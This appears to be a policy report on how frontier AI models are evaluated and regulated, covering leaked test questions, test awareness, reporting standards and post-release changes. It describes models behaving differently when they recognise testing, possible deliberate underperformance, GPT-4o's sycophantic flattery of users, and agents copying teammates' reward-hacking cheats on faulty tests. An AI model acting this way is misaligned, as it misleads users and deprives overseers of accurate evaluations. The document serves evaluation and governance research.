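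Outside evaluators often lack the time and access to test a model that thoroughly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually see only a model's outputs. If they could also examine its internal workings or fine-tune it, they could find abilities that ordinary questioning misses. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the term. The paper proposes three levels of access, so that a minor update might need only the lowest and a model with a large jump in ability might need the highest.

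### Governments test the same models

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore measured 89.9% on a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the answers and how much reasoning it allowed. After corrections, Singapore measured 96.2%.

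Singapore's team found the error because two other teams had run the same test. It could hardly have noticed the error alone, because 89.9% is a believable score. A developer could get the same benefit by asking a second group of staff to repeat its most important evaluations without seeing the first group's code.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores ranged from 73.3% for the UK team to 82.7% for the US team. This time the gap came from legitimate differences in method rather than a mistake. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold could therefore get a different answer depending on which approach it used.

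The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the best safety score in any language was about 57%, compared with a high of about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The models and topics differed, but the gap suggests that developers can't rely on conversational tests to learn how safely a model behaves as an agent.

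The exercise also tested the common practice of using another model to grade transcripts when there are thousands to read. Two such graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases about whether the agent had behaved safely. In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the reviewers. The reviewers could see the AI's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them, so the true disagreement could be larger. A developer that relies on an AI grader without checking a sample by hand may think its model is considerably safer than it is.

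#### Faults in the test itself

In the hacking part of the exercise, testers gave two openly available models ten attempts at each task. *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the full report (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a search of the transcripts for signs of technical faults such as missing files and broken services. On one of the two benchmarks, such signs appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and each model failed all ten attempts.

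These faults made the models look weaker than they were. A capable model could work around many of them, so such errors probably affect weaker models most. The testers found the faults only by reading what the models had done, and from the score alone they would have thought the model wasn't very good at hacking.

Step-by-step reasoning was part of the winning approach on the reading test in 2024, but in the 2025 hacking tests, adding instructions to reason that way reduced one model's score on the easier benchmark from 67.5% to 62%. Making a model's choice of words more random also lowered scores, though the summary and the full report differ on which of the two models this affected.

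Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, which suggested in 2025 that 2.5 million was enough for hacking tests. A year later, McFadyen and colleagues found that it was not enough for stronger models, so advice about budgets needs updating as models improve.

### Questions that leak into training

A test becomes less informative once its questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of questions of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions in the test. It will get those 20 right and 40% of the other 80, for a score of 52%. The developer will overestimate the model's ability by 12 percentage points.

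For a test of dangerous knowledge, that error at least encourages caution. Leaks do more harm when the test measures good behaviour, because a model that has seen the exact requests it should refuse may refuse all of them and still comply when a user rewords them.

Developers can also fit a model to a test even if the test hasn't leaked. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to find one that does well on a particular benchmark, and they worry that the same could happen with safety tests.

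A developer could measure the effect of leaked test questions by writing new ones that are equally hard and comparing the scores. The developer is best placed to do this because it can search its training data for the old questions. The 2025 transparency index found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions, so some developers would probably learn something new if a rule required the comparison.

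Keeping questions secret prevents most leaks but makes results harder to interpret. Readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether the 33 bioweapons questions required simple facts or detailed planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with sensitive details removed.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

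The wording of the question mattered here too. A model could score little better than chance on prompts that brought out this ability in another, so Li and colleagues chose the best set of prompts for each model. They also found that all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A study that took its real conversations mostly from one company's models could therefore rank other companies' models wrongly.

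This experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but they may not think about it unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* examines more directly how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with this awareness, then strengthened or weakened them while models handled harmful requests. When they made a model called Qwen3 less aware, the share of harmful tasks it carried out in realistic scenarios rose from 20% to 42%. With another model, QwQ, it was greater awareness that raised the share, from 36% to 56%, perhaps because the model took the exercise for a harmless simulation.

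If Qwen3's developer had relied on ordinary tests, it might have thought the model about twice as safe as it would be with real users. QwQ's developer might have made the opposite mistake, so adding a fixed margin to every score would not correct for test awareness. Altering a model's internal activity may also change more than its awareness of being tested, so the exact percentages are less informative than the finding that the two models' safety results changed in opposite directions.

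A developer can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the openly available models it examined, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found them extremely rare. The absence of such remarks doesn't prove that a model is unaware of being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported more generally in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

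Testers can cause some of the problem. The study of unspoken awareness found that this awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings looked. It disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers deleted instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. Developers can easily try such changes.

An outside evaluator once declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was probably more useful to the developer than a reassuring score would have been. Anthropic acknowledges that when one model misbehaves more often than another in its own audits, the difference may partly reflect which version of the test its staff happened to find.

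### What "no danger found" assumes

A developer that reports no dangerous ability has observed only that its testers could not get the model to do certain tasks. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what else must be true before anyone can conclude that the model is safe.

A proxy task is a safe stand-in for a real attack. A model's failure at one is reassuring only if the attack requires the skill the task measures. For example, a developer might test whether a model can design a piece of DNA, assuming that an attacker would have to design one. If the attacker could buy a suitable sample instead, a model that fails the test may still be dangerous.

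Relying on test results also means assuming that testers brought out the model's full ability. The experiments with larger budgets show how easily testers can miss some of it. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could justify this assumption when the risk is misuse, especially if its testers have better access than the public, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no way to justify it for a model that acts by itself and might deliberately underperform.

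The remaining assumption is that no other route to harm exists. Weapons experts may be able to list the routes a human attacker would find, though this is harder if the attacker is a government. An autonomous model might find a route that no human has considered.

The conclusion depends on all three assumptions. If they are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, it should be only 73% sure of the conclusion.

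Developers who use today's tests to plan for later models also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough to stop training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can reliably predict how much warning there will be, or whether there will be any.

They propose that developers publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, that independent experts review both, and that development stop if the reasons are inadequate. They say many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so for some risks this would amount to a ban on building more powerful models. A legislature that doesn't want a ban could still require publication and expert review. Staff who have to write down why no other route to harm exists may discover that nobody has looked for one, which would teach a developer more than another benchmark score.

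### A rule that fixes the tests

The simplest way to make results comparable is to require every developer to run the same tests. This also stops developers from choosing tests that avoid a particular finding. But a test that separates models well one year may be useless the next. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If New York had written that tier into its law in 2025, developers would have had to start using it in January 2027, when it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

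Old tests for dangerous capabilities are still somewhat useful, because a regulator may want to know that a model can do nearly all the tasks in them. But they can't be used to measure how much more capable the next model is. Developers would also have little reason to run tests that aren't on the required list.

Governments can slow the ageing of tests by keeping the questions private and replacing them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

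Developers that currently skip fixed tests would learn the most from them. The leading companies already run the best-known benchmarks because customers and investors look at the scores. Even these companies could learn something new from a secret government test, but they would learn much more from the transcripts than from a single score. In the joint exercise, testers needed the transcripts to see whether a model had failed because it was weak or because a file was missing.

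### A rule that fixes the procedure

A regulator could instead let developers choose their tests but set rules for how they run them. Developers would have to test the version they intend to release and, for dangerous abilities, a version without safeguards. The rules could set a minimum number of attempts, list the tools the model must have and require human checks of any AI grader. The EU already requires standardised protocols, but regulators still need to agree on these details.

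Experience from the joint exercises suggests some ways to standardise tests. UK AISI recommends trying different settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report results across a range of budgets, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving at the largest one.

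A rule should probably not specify a number of tokens, because the number would become outdated. The usual budget for FrontierMath rose from 100,000 tokens to a million, and models have since scored higher with 10 million. A requirement to continue until the score stops rising would last longer, but it would be expensive. Running 71 hacking exercises five times each with 50 million tokens could take almost 18 billion tokens for one model, and even that budget did not reach the point where scores stop rising. A regulator would need to let developers stop at a reasonable cost, provided they report that the score was still rising.

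This kind of rule seems the most likely of the three to teach developers something. A company that tests its model with a small budget and a few attempts doesn't know what the model would do with more, and it would find out by following the required procedure. Companies that already test thoroughly would benefit less, and they might also spend money on a prescribed method when they have a better one.

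Procedures can't ensure that a test measures the right thing. A developer could follow every instruction and run the test with a huge budget, but still learn little about real danger if the task is a poor proxy for it.

### A rule that fixes the report

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It covers how the test relates to a real threat, how testers scored it and elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed on the same questions and what the developer concluded. Developers can give sensitive details to an independent body, which confirms that it has seen them. STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a bad test could still get full marks if the company described it well enough.

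Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM checklist. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the required information. No report fully described how testers had elicited the model's abilities, and none specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The comparison is not a neutral measure of the companies' performance, because the reports appeared before STREAM existed and all three people who did the comparison had helped to write the checklist. It does show that each company left out details that another published.

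Filling in the checklist could sometimes require new work. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Google's staff may have made this comparison privately. If they hadn't, filling in a required line for human scores would have shown them that the model was about as good as an expert, as well as better than its predecessor.

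STREAM also calls for a measure of uncertainty, results under alternative conditions and predictions about the near future. A developer that hasn't run a test more than once can't report how much the results vary between runs. Under a voluntary standard, or a law that only requires it to report existing results, it can leave that item blank. A disclosure rule would start to work like a duty to test only if developers had to complete every item.

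Two other lines cover how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed. They take little effort to fill in, and an executive could learn from the answers that the team had only two days to study a worrying result, or that one of its biologists did not accept the conclusion.

### What the standards bodies have produced

Official standards are still at an early stage. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, has published draft practices for automated benchmark tests and invited comments. NIST (2026) said in February that a meeting CAISI held in San Diego in December 2025 had led to a preliminary international consensus, and that this consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

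In July 2026 the network of government institutes, by then renamed NAAIMES, published a best-practice guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The network's members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya (UK AISI, 2026). The guide begins with how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose suitable tests. Government testers from different countries could produce more comparable results by following the guide, but it doesn't bind developers.

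The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU AI Act, mainly for high-risk applications such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their original deadline in 2025. In the meantime, companies that build general-purpose models rely on the code of practice. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for risks. It doesn't require tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer could be certified without learning what its model can do.

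A smaller standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as enough technical access to assess the feature being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Clearer terms would reduce the time evaluators spend negotiating access, which could help when they have only a few days.

### The case for leaving the method to developers

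The experiments also give developers a good argument against detailed rules. The best prompt for one model can be nearly useless for another, and instructions that raise scores on one test can lower them on others. A developer's staff have usually worked with a model for months before release, and they can see its internal activity and fine-tune it. They are more likely than a standards committee to know how to get its best performance. A fixed method that suited an older model could make a dangerous new one look safe.

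However, staff who know how to bring out a model's best performance also know how to get a lower score. McCaslin and colleagues describe the practice of reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model appear less dangerous than it would be after someone found a way around them. Developers may do this without intending to mislead, because a team under pressure to finish has a strong incentive to accept the first plausible setup that produces a reassuring score.

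A rule could keep the advantages of both approaches by setting a minimum procedure, letting developers add any other methods they like, and requiring them to report the highest score that any method produced. This would prevent a developer from choosing a weak method, but it would also bring back the problem from the economic models, since a developer that must publish its highest score has less reason to look for a higher one. Government or independent testers could restore some of that incentive by running their own tests, because a developer that expects them to find a higher score within weeks would rather find it first.

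## What happens to test results when a system changes after release

An evaluation describes a system as it was on the day of testing. Developers keep changing their systems after release, sometimes every week, and customers change them too. Even if every pre-launch test was sound, a developer that relies on its transparency report may soon be wrong about its own product. In the best-documented cases, developers found out largely from their users.

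### Which changes a developer can foresee

| Change after release | What is different | What a developer could find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | The model itself | Very little, because the new version doesn't exist yet |
| New hidden instructions (the system prompt) | The text that the developer places before each user's messages | How much the model's behaviour varies across likely instructions |
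| Faults in the serving software | The way the developer's computers run the model | Almost nothing about any particular fault |
| Added tools, memory or thinking time | What the model can draw on while it works | The effect of additions already planned |
| Fine-tuning by customers, or of downloaded weights | The model, in someone else's hands | How easily a little extra training removes its safeguards |
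| Use in groups | What each agent reads from other agents | How agents behave in the kinds of team customers are likely to build |

A developer can test the effects of tools, fine-tuning and teamwork before release and report the results. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls on companies to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer that offers its weights for download has to do this before release, because it can't recall the copies. However good the first report was, developers still need to test new weights and check for serving faults after release.

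### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of how test results change after release, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, did much better on the same task in June than in March.

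*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, criticised an earlier version of the study. All 500 numbers in that version were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero, although neither could do the mathematics. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The researchers had also marked computer code only on whether it ran exactly as the model wrote it, so the June version lost points for surrounding its code with other text, even if the code was correct.

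The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study that includes composite numbers. They suggest that the March model was doing better than guessing, but the critics' results do not. The results may differ because the critics left out composite numbers with small factors, which are easier to recognise. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or getting worse.

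Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the study confused ability with behaviour. They say a model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that the developer doesn't repeat, and that cheaper, more frequent fine-tuning mostly affects which of those abilities the model displays. If so, results from tests of dangerous abilities should go out of date slowly, while results about how a model treats its users could change with any update. This argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2023. The EU code lists further training, additional tools and more computing power per answer among the changes that can alter a model's capabilities.

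A transparency report on the March version of GPT-4 could not have shown what the June version would do. Only a second test could have, and it would have mainly helped businesses that had built products on the model and whose carefully chosen prompts might stop working. OpenAI offered them dated copies of the model, but kept each one available for only a few months.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

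In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's reviews.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and launched the update.

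OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The mistake lasted only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

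OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing each change separately could not have shown.

A duty to report would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI had no sycophancy result to report. It published system cards only for "big new launches", and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. SB 53 would not have helped either, since sycophancy falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU code, which came out three months later, might have helped slightly. It gives public mental health as an example for companies to consider when they list possible risks, and a company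 that took this seriously might have written a test for sycophancy.

The people who approved the launch already knew of the testers' doubts, so a form asking about disagreement among staff would have told them nothing new, though it might have made the doubts harder to dismiss. They had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

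### Faults around an unchanged model

A system can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that delivered its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make a model discard the most likely next word. An earlier repair had hidden this fault without the engineers knowing, and they exposed it when they removed the repair, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

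Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and released most of the fixes in the first half of September.

A standard benchmark could easily have missed the first fault because it initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a tester had sent 1,000 questions to the live service, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had failed all eight, its score would have fallen by less than a point, which is well within the range of chance. On August 29, an unrelated change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If the fault had turned a third of those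 answers from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by about five points, and a test run during that hour would have had a fair chance of detecting it.

These faults arose after release, so no report written before then could have mentioned them. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and deciding to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

#### The same problem in 2026

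Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring with Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced the assistant's default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the assistant forgetful. On April 16 it added a hidden instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

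Customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's other agent software, had no such problems. A system card for the model would have stayed accurate while the product got worse. The EU code applies to models rather than finished products, but companies following it are expected to consider the software around a model when they assess the model's risks.

Before release, Anthropic knew more about the effects of some changes than others. Its tests had shown that less reasoning would make the assistant slightly less capable, and it accepted this in return for speed until users persuaded it otherwise. Human and automated code reviews missed the deletion bug, as did several kinds of test. Weeks of testing showed no harm from the instruction about length, but the company ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

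Of the three changes, the instruction is the one that a duty to run those broader tests first would most clearly have caught. Anthropic now requires those tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. When staff reran the company's automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug if given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

All these faults made Claude less useful, not more dangerous. Changes that could make a model more dangerous deserve more attention from regulators. A higher default level of reasoning, for example, could increase a model's hacking ability, and the increase could be just as easy to miss. Faults can also affect safeguards. A gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

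### Agents that cheat in company

An agent may behave differently just because it can see what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

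In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer that had tested only agents working alone could have truthfully reported that the model rarely cheated, but the report would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved in a team.

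Cheating depended more on what the agents had read than on the size of their team, so testing more agents at once would not have revealed the problem. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. A customer could easily put such a sentence in an agent's instructions without meaning to encourage cheating.

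Catching cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% when they warned others about the faulty test.

Agents carried the habit over to new problems only under some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

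Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are much better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real use.

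Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. By late 2026 a developer could hardly call the use of agents in teams unforeseeable, since OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Under the EU code, a material change in how people use a model, or in the systems they build it into, can be a reason for a new assessment. SB 53 does not require a new report when customers start using a model in teams of agents, because nobody has modified the model.

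### When the law requires a new assessment

Deciding when to retest is hardest for a developer that makes many small changes. Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test at launch, the developer's danger threshold is 50%, and each weekly update raises the score by one percentage point. The model will reach the threshold in week 20, although no single update looks important. The developer may have split one large improvement into 20 pieces to avoid a new report, or it may normally release small updates.

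#### California's "substantially modified" model

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a large developer's model is "substantially modified", but the act's text in AGORA does not define the term, so each developer decides in its framework what counts. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update three of the act's definitions, but this term is not one of them.

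In the example, how often the company must report would depend largely on which version it uses for comparison. If it defines a substantial modification as a gain of five points over the previous version, it will never have to report. If it measures the gain from the last version it reported on, it will report every five weeks, or about ten times a year. Both rules use a five-point threshold and could look equally strict to a casual reader of the framework. A legislature could close this loophole by requiring developers to add up all changes since the last report.

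The law probably doesn't apply to customers who fine-tune a finished model. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the amount needed to qualify.

#### Europe's updated Model Report

Under the EU code, companies have to consider whether anything has materially undermined their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also have to list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Making this list could teach a developer about its own system before any change occurs, because staff have to work out which test results depend on conditions such as the model having no internet access.

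If a company deliberately makes a material change, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers a change later, such as a serving fault, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment. The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the company sets in advance by time, computing power, tools or other measures. The company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with several exceptions.

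Splitting a change into pieces is less useful under these rules. One exception to the six-monthly update covers models whose capabilities haven't changed, but the code measures change from the last report, not the last update, so the example company could not claim the exception after 26 small improvements. By then, however, its model would be scoring 56% and would have passed the danger threshold six weeks earlier. The lighter tests should detect that the model has passed the threshold in time if the company schedules them often enough.

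Another exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, even if it has "minor increases" in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If companies could always compare a model with its immediate predecessor, they could ignore a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The code partly prevents this by requiring the earlier model to have had a full assessment itself, unless it was already on the market when the code came out.

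Fully assessing every update would take a lot of time and work. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design them and analyse the results. A company that released weekly updates and spent four weeks assessing each one would always have four rounds of testing under way, and customers would get each improvement four weeks late. Companies can reuse earlier work that still applies, so the actual work and delay should be less. Even so, the rule gives them a reason to combine changes into a few large releases. They could then test the changes together, which OpenAI needed to do with GPT-4o, but it would be harder to tell which change had caused a problem.

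### Permission for changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the company makes them. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that contains AI can include a plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the company must follow the plan exactly and submit a new application for any change that the plan doesn't cover or that fails the plan's criteria.

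*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The update plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers had to test the new version on patients whose data they had not used in training, and check that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

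Fixed targets stop a company from lowering its standards gradually. If a regulator only required each version to be no more than two points worse than the last, five updates could make a device ten points worse without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's overall targets don't move, so spreading a decline over several updates wouldn't help a company meet them.

For the weekly developer, a plan could allow updates without further review as long as the hacking score stayed below 40%. The company would run one automated test a week and would have to stop for a full evaluation in week 10, ten weeks before the score reached the danger threshold. Most of the work would come at the beginning, when the company and the regulator had to agree on the tests. Unless a plan for GPT-4o mentioned the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI would have needed new permission to use it. But the plan would have caught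 the sycophancy only if somebody had thought to include a test for it.

Only 28 of the 168 medical devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A general-purpose model would be harder to plan for, because it has no single task for which a company could define success in advance. Plans would probably work best for routine updates that aren't meant to add new abilities.

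### Regular tests and complaints from users

A simpler approach is to label every version and repeat the same tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone thinks the model has changed. That way, a company can't avoid a test by calling an update minor. *ChatLog* (2023) was an early attempt to do this from outside the company. It collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day.

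Repeated tests detect gradual change much better when the developer compares each version with a fixed starting point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change from one week to the next, the example company would need about 39,000 questions for each version. After ten weeks the total change would be ten points, which it could detect with about 400 questions for each version. A company that compared each version only with the previous one could test every week and never notice the trend.

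Labels help less with faults in the serving software. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same name and weights before and after Anthropic's routing error, so only tests of the live service could have shown a difference. Automated tests of this kind are cheap enough to run weekly or even daily, but they measure only what someone has thought to include.

Monitoring real use can reveal problems that nobody has thought of. The EU code suggests collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults and watching public forums. It also requires companies to give suitable outside evaluators free access to a model after release, usually including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Monitoring requires staff to sort through complaints, and it can reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's engineers took longer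 to find the 2025 faults partly because the company restricts their access to customers' conversations.

User complaints reveal some problems much better than others. Programmers quickly notice when an assistant loses track of what it was doing, but many users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release liked it. Someone who discovers that a model has become better at breaking into computer networks may have good reason not to report it. Developers can rely on customers to report many quality problems, but they have to look for dangerous new abilities themselves.
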